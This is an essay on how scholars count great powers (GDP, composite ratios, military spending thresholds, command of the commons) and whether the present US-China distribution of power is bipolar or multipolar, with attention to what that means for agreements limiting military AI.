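# Bipolar or Multipolar: The US-China Distribution of Power and the Control of Military AI

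## What poles, great powers and arms control are

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use for tasks ranging from logistics and intelligence analysis to choosing targets, steering weapons and advising commanders. Governments have argued for more than a decade about whether to limit some of these uses. Over the same period, scholars and governments have disagreed about whether the world has one great power, two or many. The distribution of power bears on whose consent a rule on military AI would need.

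In February 2026 Spain hosted the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series that began in The Hague in 2023. The United States and China both refused to sign its non-binding declaration, according to ECDPM's *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism*, which leaves open whether such declarations change anything in practice without the strongest states. Other governments find it hard to sign principles that the great powers might oppose, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*. A bargain between Washington and Beijing would solve most of the problem if only those two states matter, but if many do, it would leave the rest free to build what the two have given up.

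### Poles, great powers and superpowers

A pole is a state strong enough that other states must plan around it, which in most accounts means a great power. Polarity is the number of poles in the international system. Scholars disagree about what makes a state a great power. Jennifer Lind, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, collects the competing definitions in *Back to Bipolarity* (2024). John Mearsheimer's definition requires a state that could put up a serious fight in an all-out conventional war against the strongest state. Nuno Monteiro's requires one that can sustain military and political operations, unaided, in at least one important region beyond its own, and on a similar level to the strongest state. Monteiro's test is much stricter, since a country that could only inflict heavy losses on an invader at its own border might pass Mearsheimer's but would fail his.

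A workable middle course is to call a state a great power if it can sustain a serious military and political contest with the strongest state. It does not have to win or come close to parity. The Soviet Union kept up such a contest for decades, although by Lind's figures its economy was never more than about 44 percent the size of the American one.

A superpower is a great power that is far ahead of the next state in rank. The theorist Hans Morgenthau used the word in this sense for the United States and the Soviet Union. The distinction between superpowers and other great powers explains why almost everyone calls the Cold War bipolar, even though the scholarly list on which Lind relies has six great powers for the years 1950 to 1990 (China, France, Germany, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States). The top two were far ahead of the other four. Kenneth Waltz, whose writing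 shaped much of this debate, also counted two poles, but he did so by removing the European powers from the list of great powers after 1945.

Scholars also disagree about which kinds of strength make a state a pole. *Polarity in the Context of U.S.-China Competition* distinguishes an approach that compares population, territory, wealth, armed forces and technology from one that also counts ideological appeal and whether other states treat the country as a pole. The article itself favors counting only military power, with wealth mattering because it pays for that power. Its best evidence is that scholars class the late 1930s as multipolar, even though in 1937 the United States had about 35 percent of world manufacturing, the Soviet Union 14, Germany 11 and Japan 3.5. They do so because a state's factories do not make other states plan around it until they are turned to war production. The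 objection is that this may happen very soon, as it did with American factories after 1941.

For the kinds of polarity themselves, the Stimson Center's *Multipolarity is more dangerous than bipolarity for the United States* (2023), a paper that disputes the claim in its own title, has the usual definitions:

- **Unipolarity**: one state is so far ahead that the others can hardly challenge it. The standard case is the 1990s, when the Soviet Union had collapsed and the United States had no rival.
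- **Bipolarity**: two fairly well-matched states dominate the system between them, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the Cold War.
- **Multipolarity**: three or more states of comparable rank compete for position. Europe before 1914 is the best-known case, with Britain, France, Germany, Russia and Austria-Hungary among the players.

Multipolarity can be balanced, with power spread fairly evenly, or unbalanced, with one or two states clearly ahead. The Stimson Center describes the present as unbalanced multipolarity, while Lind describes it as bipolarity. The two labels can describe almost the same facts, with two leading states and several capable ones some way behind, and much of the disagreement is over whether the states behind count as poles. The same problem arises with the past. The Stimson Center notes that three analyses of 1919 classified it as unipolar, balanced multipolar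 and unbalanced multipolar.

### Polarity and polarisation

Polarisation is how far states have sorted themselves into opposing blocs. People often confuse it with polarity because the early Cold War had both two superpowers and two tight alliances. Frank Wayman's *Bipolarity and War* (1984) distinguishes the two. Europe before 1914 had several great powers and no dominant pair, yet alliances had drawn most of them into two camps. In the early 1970s, two superpowers still dominated Europe, but their blocs had loosened, somewhat in their alliances and more in their trade.

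Wayman also checked whether the concentration of power in two states and the grouping of states into alliances tend to move together. Using data at roughly five-year intervals from 1815 to 1965, he compared the top two powers' share of the major powers' capabilities with an index of how far alliances had reduced the number of independent players. The correlation was 0.01, effectively zero. He called the work preliminary, and formal alliances are a crude measure of friendship and hostility. He also acknowledged that other researchers had found the two rising together during the Cold War, which may be why people still treat them as one thing.

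Polarity affects how many strong states have to agree on a rule. Polarisation can make agreement harder, because it may leave few or no states between the two camps to offer neutral ground, carry proposals and mediate. Wayman's example is Paris, which both the United States and North Vietnam could accept as a meeting place in 1968.

Current commentary still confuses polarity with polarisation. In The Star's *Beyond bipolar* (2025), a Chinese commentator, Wang, describes a world of "two superpowers and many strong powers" but denies that it is bipolar because it lacks rival alliance blocs. The description is about polarity and the denial is about polarisation, so both can be right. The Lowy Institute's *Asia Has No Hegemon* is more precise, saying that Asia has two superpowers but no opposing blocs because most countries there hedge by keeping ties with both.

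By the definitions above, hedging lowers polarisation, but it adds a pole only when the hedging state becomes strong enough that others must plan around it. *The Hedgers* (Laïdi and Tiberghien, 2026) treats it as an open question whether hedging by the larger states of the Global South makes the world multipolar. A group of states is also not a pole just because its members' combined economy is large. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa formed BRICS and have since enlarged it, but its members' interests are too mixed for it to act as one, as Foreign Policy's *Stop Saying the World Is Multipolar* argues.

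### Arms control and confidence-building

Arms control means agreed limits on the weapons states build, hold, deploy or use. Larsen and Smith (2024), in *Arms Control at a Crossroads*, describe it as an arrangement to regulate some aspect of military capability, such as the number, type, location or readiness of weapons. Disarmament goes further and aims to eliminate a whole class of weapons. Arms control assumes that the parties will remain armed rivals but share some interests. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin listed these in 1961, in a passage reprinted in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009): avoiding a war that neither side wants, reducing the costs and risks of the competition, and limiting the violence if war comes. Donald Brennan, writing the same year, included limits on how forces are used as well as on their size. His wider definition suits software, which can't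 be counted the way missiles can. Under it, a rule that only a person may authorise a certain kind of strike is arms control even if it removes no weapons.

Much of the experience behind these ideas comes from arms control between two parties. Larsen and Smith explain the rise of arms control in the Cold War as a response to both nuclear weapons and the bipolar system. They also point to a long record of treaties with more parties, including those on chemical and biological weapons. But they judge that the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions have had limited effects because the great powers did not fully back them.

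A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step, such as a hotline or advance notice of an exercise, that reduces misunderstanding between states without limiting their forces. In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, Puscas (2024) traces the modern practice to the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow, which the two governments used during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. The 1975 Helsinki Final Act established the term in diplomacy. In it, 35 states agreed to notify one another of major military activities and exchange information about them.

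In practice, confidence-building measures and arms control overlap. *Military Confidence-Building Measures*, from the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), lists hotlines and joint sports events as examples, but also caps on the number of weapons in use and taking troops off alert. A better guide than the label is whether a measure removes something a force could otherwise do, as a cap does but a hotline does not. By that test, the AI dialogue and incident channel that the United States and China agreed to in September 2026 are confidence-building measures, and Lonergan (2026) classifies them that way in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* They would not restrain either country's work on AI or change the balance between the two, and they include no enforcement and no verification, which is a way for each party to check that the other keeps its word.

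How confidence-building measures are classified matters politically. Puscas reports that in the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, several governments have insisted that such measures must not become a substitute for a binding treaty, while others regard them as a goal in their own right. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, recommends confidence-building measures for AI but accepts that they cannot replace treaties.

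Agreements of either sort also differ in membership. A bilateral agreement has two parties. A multilateral one is open to many states or to all. One example is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties according to Just Security and is the forum for the autonomous weapons talks. Some scholars define "multilateral" by more than numbers. *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Unilateralism in Foreign Policy* recounts that the political scientist John Ruggie reserved the word for arrangements based on general principles common to all members. A minilateral agreement is made among a small chosen group, larger than a bilateral agreement but smaller than a multilateral one. Moisés Naím, who championed the idea in 2009, wanted to include the smallest number of countries that could have the largest possible effect on a problem. That is sensible advice, but negotiators must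 already know which countries those are, and for military AI the answer depends on how the technology is used.

### The main kinds of military AI

Decision-support systems sift intelligence, compare courses of action or recommend targets, but leave the decision, at least formally, to a person. One example is Palantir's Maven system, which *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart* (Ariga, 2026) mentions as a NATO intelligence tool. Because a private company makes Maven, an armed force can acquire this kind of capability even if its country lacks a leading AI industry.

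Autonomous weapons are commonly described as systems that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*). States still dispute the definition. India, Japan and Singapore want the term to cover only weapons that do all three things, since a looser wording might include guided missiles. Most others think that "select" already includes "identify". China, Israel, Russia and the United States insist on keeping the word "lethal", which most states would drop. Each choice changes which weapons are under discussion, and therefore which countries have something to lose.

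AI cyber tools find flaws in software and help to exploit or repair them. *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2026) summarises five regional consultations held in 2025. The worries that governments raised there included the convergence of AI with cyber operations and the spread of AI-enabled capabilities to non-state armed groups, which will not sign any agreement.

In nuclear command and warning, AI may help detect an incoming attack, sort the data that reaches leaders or run the communications that carry their orders. Militaries may use few such systems, but an error in one could be the worst of any in military AI. Lonergan finds that Washington and Beijing share this concern in particular. The consent of the nine states with nuclear weapons matters most here.

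No single negotiation covers this range. UNIDIR has warned that the talks on lethal autonomous weapons, however they end, cannot address all the risks of military AI. The number of poles in the world at large is therefore a separate question from the number of states that matter for a given military use of AI, meaning those without which a rule would achieve little.

The number of poles can differ widely from the number of states that matter for arms control, as nuclear weapons show. Lind holds that having them is not enough to make a state a great power, and hardly anyone would call Pakistan or North Korea a pole, but a rule on AI in nuclear warning would have a serious gap if it omitted both countries. Rank in AI is a third measure. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has called the United States and China "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world", while Liu (2026), in *Away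 from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, denies that the race is simply a contest between them. Even if Bessent's ranking is right, it does not determine who can field a cheap autonomous drone. In a world with two poles, nine states could matter for nuclear warning and dozens for drones. There could also be five poles but only two states that matter for the most capable AI models.

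## How great powers are counted, and the case that there are two

Counting poles means comparing the strength of states, and the count depends heavily on the measure. Political scientists have long used the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), which averages a country's share of the world total on six things: population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military spending. All six favor size, so the index does not distinguish well between a large backward economy and a large advanced one. Lind lists some of its odd results. By CINC, the Soviet Union overtook the United States in the 1970s, just as it was failing to keep up with new technology. On the same index, China was nearly level with the United States in the 1980s, and in 2007 India was the world's third power, far ahead of France, Germany and Britain. Steel output was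 a fair guide to a country's capacity for war in 1914, but it no longer was by 1975.

Gross domestic product (GDP) is now the more common starting point. International organisations publish it for nearly every country, and the economist Angus Maddison estimated it for past centuries. GDP has a milder form of the same flaw, because a huge, poor population can produce a large total and consume almost all of it, leaving little for weapons. GDP per capita is a rough guide to how much is left over and how advanced the economy is. But it ignores size, so Luxembourg ranks above the United States.

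The political scientist Michael Beckley combined the two in his 2018 book *Unrivaled*. As Layne explains in *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, Beckley wanted a balance sheet for each country, with the costs of feeding, policing and protecting its people subtracted from its assets. His shortcut is to multiply GDP by GDP per capita. The composite ratio is that product divided by the same product for the leading state. Because GDP per capita is just GDP divided by population, the formula simplifies to:

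composite ratio = (GDP ratio)² ÷ population ratio

A country with an economy as large as America's and four times as many people would score 25 percent as high. The squaring also magnifies any error in the GDP figure, which matters a good deal for China. Emma Ashford, a reviewer in the roundtable, praised the attention to costs but warned that Beckley's framework has flaws of its own. Beckley concluded that the United States would remain the only superpower for decades.

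Scholars usually measure military strength by spending and the number of people in uniform. Neither figure shows how good the weapons are or how well the troops fight. The most convincing studies assess which of two countries would prevail in a specific mission, such as an invasion across a strait. But such studies can't produce a count of great powers, so scholars still use the cruder figures.

### A threshold drawn from history

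Each of these measures ranks countries, but none shows how strong a state must be to count as a great power. Lind looks for that cut-off in the historical record. She asks which existing measures pick out the states that historians already call great powers, and how strong those states were compared with the strongest state. She does not define power or propose a new measure of it.

She starts with a list of great powers from 1820 to 1990 that most scholars accept. It begins with Austria, France, Prussia, Russia and the United Kingdom, then adds Italy in 1860 and Japan and the United States in 1900. For the Cold War, it includes the six states named earlier, among them China, France and Germany. The leading state is the United Kingdom until 1890 and the United States afterwards.

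For each decade, she then divides each great power's figure by the leading state's. One observation, for example, is French GDP in 1950 as a share of American GDP that year. She has 76 observations for the economic measures and 92 for the military ones. She sorts them from lowest to highest, calls the middle half the normal range, and treats the bottom of that range as the threshold for a great power.

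She also checks whether each measure separates great powers from other states, using 969 observations that include middle powers and smaller states. GDP, the composite ratio and the two military measures do this well. GDP per capita does not, because many small countries are rich and some great powers were fairly poor. Japan's GDP per capita before the Second World War was at or below the bottom of the normal range, yet Japan built a first-rate navy. Soviet GDP per capita never exceeded 37 percent of the American level, but Soviet scientists were among the world's best in physics, mathematics and space technology. A national average hides such concentrations of wealth and talent. For example, about 50 million people live in Beijing and Shanghai, where incomes are far above China's average.

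The results, with China's position in 2023, are as follows. All figures are percentages of the leading state's.

| Measure | Normal range for great powers | Median | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 17–45 | 27 | 130 |
| GDP per capita | 38–70 | 59 | about 28 |
| Composite ratio | 8–28 | 15 | 36 |
| Military spending | 23–105 | 48 | 32 |
| Military personnel | 88–267 | 175 | 153 |

(China's figure for GDP per capita is the one that its GDP and composite ratios imply.)

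The typical great power had about a quarter of the leader's GDP and half its military spending, but usually a larger army, because the leaders, Britain and then the United States, kept fairly small ones. China is far above the normal range on GDP, above it on the composite ratio and within it on both military measures. Beckley used the same composite ratio and wrote that China "lags far behind the United States". Lind replies that China's 36 percent is more than twice the median great power's ratio. They hardly disagree about the number, but they dispute whether a challenger must come close to parity. The Soviet example supports Lind. Her article gives two figures for Soviet GDP at its peak, the 44 percent quoted earlier and 37 percent. The lower figure is probably a slip, since it matches her figure for Soviet GDP per capita, and her argument works with either.

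China's military figures are less certain than they appear in the table. Beijing does not report all of its defense spending, and its coast guard, which is active in disputes with neighbors, comes under an internal security force with a separate budget. Chinese forces have not fought a war since 1979, and Chinese leaders themselves worry about what they call "peace disease".

Both the economic and military tests are needed because some countries have the means to be great powers but choose not to be. In 1980, Japan's composite ratio was 32 percent, twice the great-power median, but its military spending was only 6 percent of that of the United States. Lind calls such countries latent powers and includes today's Japan and Germany among them.

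### The test with newer figures

Lind used data for 2023, and Russia and Germany in particular have rearmed quickly since then. The figures below combine military spending in 2025, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2026), with the International Monetary Fund's (IMF's) GDP estimates for 2026. The market-rate estimates are from the IMF's April edition, reproduced by the broker Upstox. GDP at purchasing power values goods at the same prices in every country, and Lind's economic thresholds use this kind of data. The purchasing-power figures for India and Japan are approximate, and the composite ratios use rounded populations. All numbers are percentages of the American figure.

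| | Military spending | GDP at market rates | GDP at purchasing power | Composite ratio at purchasing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 35 | 64 | 136 | 45 |
| Russia | 20 | 8 | 23 | 13 |
| Germany | 12 | 17 | 20 | 16 |
| India | 10 | 13 | 55–60 | 7–8 |
| Japan | 7 | 14 | 21 | 13 |
| *Great-power threshold* | *23* | | *17* | *8* |

China again passes every test in the table. Russia, Germany and Japan also pass both economic tests, while India passes one and is borderline on the other. Military spending is therefore the only measure in the table that clearly separates China from these four countries, and the claim that there are only two great powers depends heavily on it.

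Russia now comes close to the threshold of 23 percent of American military spending. It spent an estimated $190 billion in 2025, when the threshold was about $219 billion. The gap narrowed partly because American spending fell by 7.5 percent in real terms, mainly because Congress approved no new supplemental money for military aid to Ukraine, and SIPRI counts such aid as the donor's own military spending. If American spending had held steady, Russia would have been at about 18 percent. The estimate for Russia is also uncertain, since about 79 percent of its national defense budget is now classified. A rise of about 15 percent in the ruble against the dollar would put Russia over the threshold even if its spending in rubles didn't change.

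Market exchange rates raise a larger problem, because a ruble or a yuan buys more soldiers and shells at home than its dollar value implies. Lind notes that adjusting China's military budget for this would add well over $100 billion to it. That would bring China to at least 46 percent of the American level, close to the great-power median. A full adjustment would also bring Russia and India past the spending threshold. Russia's military spending needs to rise by only about 16 percent to reach it, and its economy is nearly three times as large at purchasing power parity as at market rates. India's military spending would have to grow by a factor of 2.4, and its economy is more than four times as large after the same adjustment.

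A full adjustment for purchasing power goes too far. Prices differ most between countries for items such as soldiers' pay and food and least for imported electronics, and SIPRI reports that sanctions have raised Russia's procurement costs. The historical spending data behind the 23 percent threshold are also in unadjusted pounds and dollars. Still, even a small part of the adjustment would bring Russia up to the spending threshold. Russia falls below it only because Lind's method uses market rates for weapons, while using purchasing power for wealth. Russia also fell short on military personnel in her data, though by less, and exchange rates don't affect that figure.

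Using market rates for everything would not settle the matter either. Because of the squaring, China's composite ratio would drop to about 10 percent, below Germany's at nearly 12. A measure that puts Germany ahead of China is hard to take seriously, which is a good reason to prefer purchasing power here.

Germany has rearmed more than Lind expected. In 2024 she wrote that it had backed away from its promises to rearm and would probably stay well below the threshold. Its military spending rose by 24 percent in 2025, the third consecutive year of double-digit growth, and it changed its constitutional borrowing limit to allow more. The government has promised to reach 3.5 percent of GDP by 2029. With an economy of today's size, that would be about $190 billion, or 20 percent of current American spending, the same share as Russia's now. Japan is much further from the threshold. It spends 1.4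 percent of GDP on its military, its highest share since 1958, and would have to spend about three and a half times as much to reach the threshold.

### What the threshold can and can't show

A typical great power easily clears the bottom of the normal range, but a quarter of the historical observations fall below it, and those are all of states that scholars accept as great powers. Russia's 20 percent is therefore weak evidence that it is not a great power. Lind requires a state to pass every test at once and notes that only China does. That standard is even stricter, and at least a quarter of the past cases would fail it.

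By Lind's figures, middle powers typically spent between 2 and 13 percent of what the leading state did. Germany, India and Japan are all inside that range, which is consistent with ranking them below the great powers. Russia's spending falls between the ranges for middle powers and great powers. Lind also counts Russia's failure to defeat Ukraine, which is not a great power, against it. This is weak evidence, because the United States failed in Vietnam and the Soviet Union failed in Afghanistan while both were superpowers.

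A better argument is that Russia's position is hard to sustain. Russia spends 7.5 percent of GDP and a fifth of its government budget on its military, the highest share that SIPRI has recorded for it. China spends 1.7 percent of GDP. If both spent at the American rate of 3.1 percent, China's military budget would be over $600 billion and Russia's under $80 billion. A great power is a state that can keep up a serious contest, so its spare capacity to spend matters as well as its current budget. But the Soviet Union spent 12 to 14 percent of GDP on its forces and lasted for decades.

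The method also depends on its starting list of great powers, which is least certain for the Cold War. Lind acknowledges that scholars agree less about which states were great powers after 1950; Waltz, for example, counted two. China, France, Germany and the United Kingdom in those years account for about 20 of the 92 military observations, and the United Kingdom, France and West Germany each spent less than a quarter of what the United States did. Removing these cases would raise the spending threshold, putting Russia further below it but also reducing or even erasing China's margin above it. Keeping them makes it hard to explain why West Germany was a great power in 1980 and Germany is not one today. Lind's procedure gives a useful idea of how unequal great powers have been, but it is too rough to settle Russia's status on a spending gap of three percentage points.

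Another objection is that thresholds from an age of steel and coal may not fit the present. Lind answers that economic strength still pays for weapons, sanctions and bribes, whatever the economy is made of, and she reports that adding data from after 1990 hardly changes the results. Her answer is a good defense of measuring wealth and spending, but a less convincing one of the exact thresholds, because the cost of competing can change. Russia has moved to buying cheaper weapons in large numbers, and according to SIPRI its drones have partly made up for lost aircraft and armored vehicles. If cheap weapons keep replacing expensive ones, a state might sustain a serious contest with a budget that is a smaller share of the leader's than was needed in the past.

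### The gap behind China

A stronger case for bipolarity uses the gap between the second most powerful state and the third instead of thresholds. The Norwegian scholar Øystein Tunsjø, whom Lind follows on this point, argues that no single attribute makes a state a superpower, whether nuclear weapons, a network of allies, global military reach or dominance of its own region. Like Morgenthau, he relies on the gap between the superpowers and the next state, which in the Cold War was Britain.

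Other scholars require a great power to have certain attributes, especially the ability to fight outside its own region, and China falls short by that standard. It had one overseas base when the United States had at least 65, according to *Bipolarity is Back* (Kupchan 2022). Lind replies that the Soviet Union could not have won an air battle over the Mediterranean or a surface battle in the Atlantic, yet was still considered a superpower. China today is ahead of the Soviet Union at its peak on almost every measure she uses. The exception is military spending, which China has plenty of room to increase. At 5 percent of GDP, its military budget would be slightly larger than the American one.

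Kupchan, of the consultancy Eurasia Group, considers the world bipolar if the two leading states are broadly peers and a substantial gap separates them from the rest. In 2020, China's military spending was 32 percent of America's, and India, in third place, spent 29 percent as much as China. China's GDP at market rates was 71 percent of America's, while Japan's was 34 percent of China's. Research spending fitted the pattern best, with China at 84 percent of the American level in 2019 and Japan at 36 percent of the Chinese level. Kupchan concluded that the world was bipolar, though lopsided because of American military strength.

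The newer figures support him on wealth. Germany now has the third-largest economy at market rates, and it is only about a quarter the size of China's. But China has fallen further behind the United States, from 71 to 64 percent of American GDP. Business Today (2026) puts American growth from 2021 to 2026 at nearly 36.5 percent and Chinese growth at about 14.7 percent, both apparently in current dollars. At purchasing power parity, China leads by $11.7 trillion and its lead is growing, according to Statistics Times (2026). By either measure, China is still far above the level of wealth a great power has needed in the past.

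The gap in military spending between China and the next-largest spender has shrunk a great deal. Russia, now third, spends 57 percent as much as China, while China spends 35 percent as much as the United States, so by this measure Russia is closer to China than China is to the United States. Exchange rates and revised estimates may explain some of the change since 2020, but part of it is real. SIPRI reports that over the decade to 2025, military spending rose by 118 percent in Germany, 96 percent in Russia, 62 percent in China and 11 percent in the United States. The United States and Russia still have far more nuclear weapons than any other state, although China's arsenal is growing fastest.

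Part of Bekkevold's case against the other candidates, in *No, the World Is Not Multipolar* (2023), is therefore out of date. He ruled out Russia because its economy was smaller than Italy's and its military budget was at most a quarter of China's. Russia's economy is still slightly smaller than Italy's, but its military budget is now more than a quarter of China's. He ruled out Japan because its economy was less than a quarter the size of China's, and that argument has grown stronger.

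Bekkevold also rejects the European Union as a pole, although NATO's European members together spent $559 billion on their militaries in 2025, well above China's total. They have separate interests and no common defense policy, and Bekkevold observes that China, Russia and the United States talk to France and Germany and seldom to the EU. A pole has to be able to make decisions as well as fund a military, and for an arms agreement it also has to be able to commit itself. At present each European government makes such commitments on its own.

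The Chinese scholar Yan Xuetong tries to bring this ability to decide into the measurement itself. Yan (2015), in *A Bipolar World is More Likely Than a Unipolar or Multipolar One*, gives this formula:

comprehensive national strength = political might × (military might + economic might + cultural might)

Because political might multiplies everything else, a badly led country gets little power from its wealth, and a country can become stronger even as its growth slows. Yan thought China was gaining strength in this way because of its anti-corruption campaign and more active foreign policy. The idea is sensible, since a state that cannot use its resources has little power. But the article gives no way to measure political might, so anyone can adjust its value until the formula produces the answer they expect.

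Yan's forecast is easier to check. He expected that only China could narrow the gap with the United States over the next decade, and in 2020 he wrote that the bipolar era had begun in 2019. The forecast has held up fairly well for total economic output but not for military spending, where Russia, Germany, India and Japan have all gained on the United States since 2016. Yan also relies on how states were aligning with Washington or Beijing, which is evidence of polarisation rather than of the number of poles.

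Lind nonetheless restated her conclusion in December 2025 in the Foreign Affairs article *The Multipolar Mirage*, whose subtitle calls America and China "the World's Only Great Powers". The idea has also spread beyond universities. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the Straits Times journalist Tan (2026) wrote in *A bipolar world is taking shape* that China's rise had brought the world closer to a two-power system.

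Lind and Bekkevold agree that India is the most likely third pole but disagree about how soon it could become one. Bekkevold puts it in the distant future, noting that India's foreign service is too small for a great power and that China had launched five times as much naval tonnage as India over the previous five years. Lind is more cautious about ruling it out, because economic rank can change fast. China's composite ratio was 2 percent in 1990 and passed the 8 percent threshold twelve years later, while Japan's rose from 6 to 21 percent in the 1960s. India's was 6 percent in her data and is now probably 7 or 8 percent.

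India's rank in the world economy is a poor guide to its standing as a great power. The IMF expects India to overtake Japan in 2027 and become the fourth-largest economy (The Express Tribune, *India expected to overtake Japan as world's 4th largest economy in 2027*, 2026). The GDP forecast for that year is $4.52 trillion for India and $4.47 trillion for Japan (凤凰网, *IMF：日本GDP明年或被印度和英国超越，降至全球第六*, 2026). Even then, India's economy at market rates would be about 14 percent the size of the US economy today. Military spending is the larger obstacle. To reach the spending threshold at market rates, India would have to raise its military budget from 2.3 percent of GDP to more than 5 percent, or grow much faster than the United States for many years.

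## The case that there are many powers, and the case that there is still one

Lind counts two great powers because only the United States and China pass all her tests of wealth and military strength. Other scholars count one, or as many as eight. Few of them dispute her figures, but they add measures she leaves out or use a higher or lower threshold for a great power.

### Many powers, with two well ahead

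In a 2023 Stimson Center paper, Emma Ashford and Evan Cooper call the present system unbalanced multipolarity. They distrust any single measure of power, partly because policymakers tend to choose the one that suits their politics. They are especially wary of Beckley's product of GDP and GDP per capita, because it so neatly supports what Washington would like to believe. Their own approach is "holistic": they compare many measures and judge the overall picture. The measures include national income, GDP in total and per person, the World Bank's estimate of national wealth (which covers skills and natural resources), a version of CINC, and the Lowy Institute's Asia Power Index, which also counts alliances and cultural influence.

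On most of these measures, China in 2023 was level with the United States or catching up. Ashford and Cooper conclude that these two countries are the most powerful but that second-tier powers also matter, and they name Japan, the United Kingdom, Germany, India, Turkey and France. Russia is not on their list, although it has far more nuclear weapons than any of the six and spends more on its military.

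Using many measures guards against picking a convenient one, but it doesn't set a threshold for what counts as a pole, so two people can study the same charts and count different numbers of poles. Most of the comparisons are also between the United States and China. They are good evidence that the American lead of the 1990s has shrunk, but they are little help in judging whether France or Turkey has become a pole. The paper also quotes a standard from Waltz that would exclude much of its second rank. He did not count a state as a great power if the strongest states "vastly outmatched" it in even one element of power. Japan would fail this test because it spends only 7 percent as much as the United States on its military.

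Ashford and Cooper mention a numerical rule from earlier studies, under which a system is unipolar if one state holds half of the world's power resources, bipolar if two states hold half between them, and multipolar if it takes three or more. The United States accounts for almost 40 percent of world military spending, according to the Munich Security Conference's 2025 report, and China spends about a third as much. Together they account for roughly half, so today's distribution is too close to the line between bipolar and multipolar for the rule to help much.

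The paper's best evidence that power has spread beyond the top two comes from the foreign policy analyst Mark Leonard. In 1950, the American camp (the United States, its NATO allies, Australia and Japan) and the communist camp (the Soviet Union, its Eastern European allies and China) together produced 88 percent of world GDP. The same groups now produce 57 percent. Nonaligned countries accounted for about 1 percent of world military spending as late as the 1960s and now account for 15 percent.

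These figures measure blocs, so they are better evidence of polarisation than of polarity. They would be the same whether the 43 percent outside the two groups belonged to one giant state or to a hundred small ones, and the reality is much closer to the second. India has the largest economy outside the two groups, and its GDP is about 13 percent of America's at market rates. Five of the six second-rank powers that Ashford and Cooper name are in the American group, so faster growth in those five would have raised the 57 percent.

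Leonard's figures show that the two Cold War camps, even if they still held together perfectly, would have a much smaller share of the world economy than they once did. The figures only track how much each group produces, so they don't directly show that the blocs have loosened. The evidence for that is elsewhere. For example, most of the old Eastern bloc has joined NATO.

The size of the fall also depends on whether economies are compared at market exchange rates or by purchasing power. In *The Long Unipolar Moment?* (2023), a debate in the magazine *Foreign Affairs*, Anne-Marie Slaughter quotes IMF figures of $26.9 trillion for the American economy, $19.4 trillion for China's and $17.8 trillion for the European Union's. Those three made up about 61 percent of a world total of roughly $105 trillion, before adding Japan, Britain or Russia. Leonard's 57 percent must therefore be based on purchasing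 power. At market rates, the old camps' share has fallen considerably less.

For arms control, the military figure matters more than the economic one. Moscow and Washington could once hope to limit nearly all the world's forces by agreeing with each other and making their allies comply. A similar bargain between today's camps would leave out about 15 percent of the world's military spending, which is a significant gap, but it would still cover the other 85 percent.

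### One power, by reach and technology

In *The Myth of Multipolarity*, Brooks and Wohlforth (2023) acknowledge that the United States is less dominant than it was twenty years ago but still rank it safely first. They call the 1990s "total unipolarity" and the present "partial unipolarity". They admit that there is a plausible case for two poles if power is measured by GDP and military spending. They consider those measures outdated because advanced weapons have become so hard to build that money no longer turns quickly into military power.

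Brooks and Wohlforth's military evidence concerns "command of the commons", the political scientist Barry Posen's term for control of the air, the open sea and space. They list 13 kinds of equipment it depends on, including nuclear submarines, aircraft carriers, satellites and heavy transport planes. China had less than a fifth of the American level in eight of the 13, and more than a third in only two, military satellites and the category of cruisers and destroyers. Differences in quality widen the gap. The United States had 68 nuclear submarines, too quiet for China to track, while China had 12 that American sensors could follow. Germany built a fleet to rival Britain's within a few years in the early twentieth century, but Brooks and Wohlforth estimate that China would need decades to match American forces.

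They measure technological strength by profits and royalties. Among the world's 2,000 largest companies, American firms took the largest share of profits in 74 percent of sectors and Chinese firms in 11 percent. In high-tech sectors, American firms took 53 percent of profits, followed by Japanese firms with 7 percent and Chinese firms with 6 percent. The United States earned $125 billion a year from foreign use of its intellectual property, while China earned almost $12 billion, up from less than $1 billion in 2014.

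Their last argument is that almost every alliance with a security guarantee ties a smaller state to the United States, and that no group of states has allied or built up arms on a scale that could offset American power.

The military evidence is the most convincing part of the case that there is still one power. It shows that China could not fight the United States on equal terms far from home, and the figures would have to change a great deal before it could. But a state can seriously contest one region without global reach, and Brooks and Wohlforth themselves write that China has created "a fiercely contested zone near its shores".

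The technology figures are weaker evidence. Profits show who earns money from an industry, which is not the same as who can make its products. Royalties also give odd results. Germany earned $59 billion and Japan $47 billion, which by this measure would make both about four or five times as advanced as China.

Waltz distinguished states' strength from their choice of partners, and Brooks and Wohlforth accept his distinction. A large network of allies is therefore evidence of alignment rather than of a state's own strength. The network makes the United States more effective, but an American president could abandon it while keeping all of the country's own military forces.

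### Does a pole have to be a peer?

Joshua Shifrinson, a political scientist at the University of Maryland, agrees that the United States is the strongest state but denies that this makes the world unipolar. He argues that the indicators Brooks and Wohlforth prefer are evidence against unipolarity if poles do not have to be roughly equal. Great powers have rarely been equals. He defines them as states with enough resources, diplomatic reach and political skill to influence other leading states' calculations in peace and "make a good showing against them in war". Scholars have always counted Austria-Hungary, imperial Japan and the Soviet Union as poles, though all three were much weaker than the strongest state of their time.

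He makes the same argument about technology. Austria-Hungary and Russia were backward by the standards of 1914, and the Soviet Union never came close to the general American level of technology. A pole needs to produce large amounts of equipment that is "good enough". China had almost no computer industry of its own in the late 1980s and is now a major producer of chips. He would also count a diverse economy, a good geographic position and nuclear weapons in a country's favor, which raises India's standing in particular.

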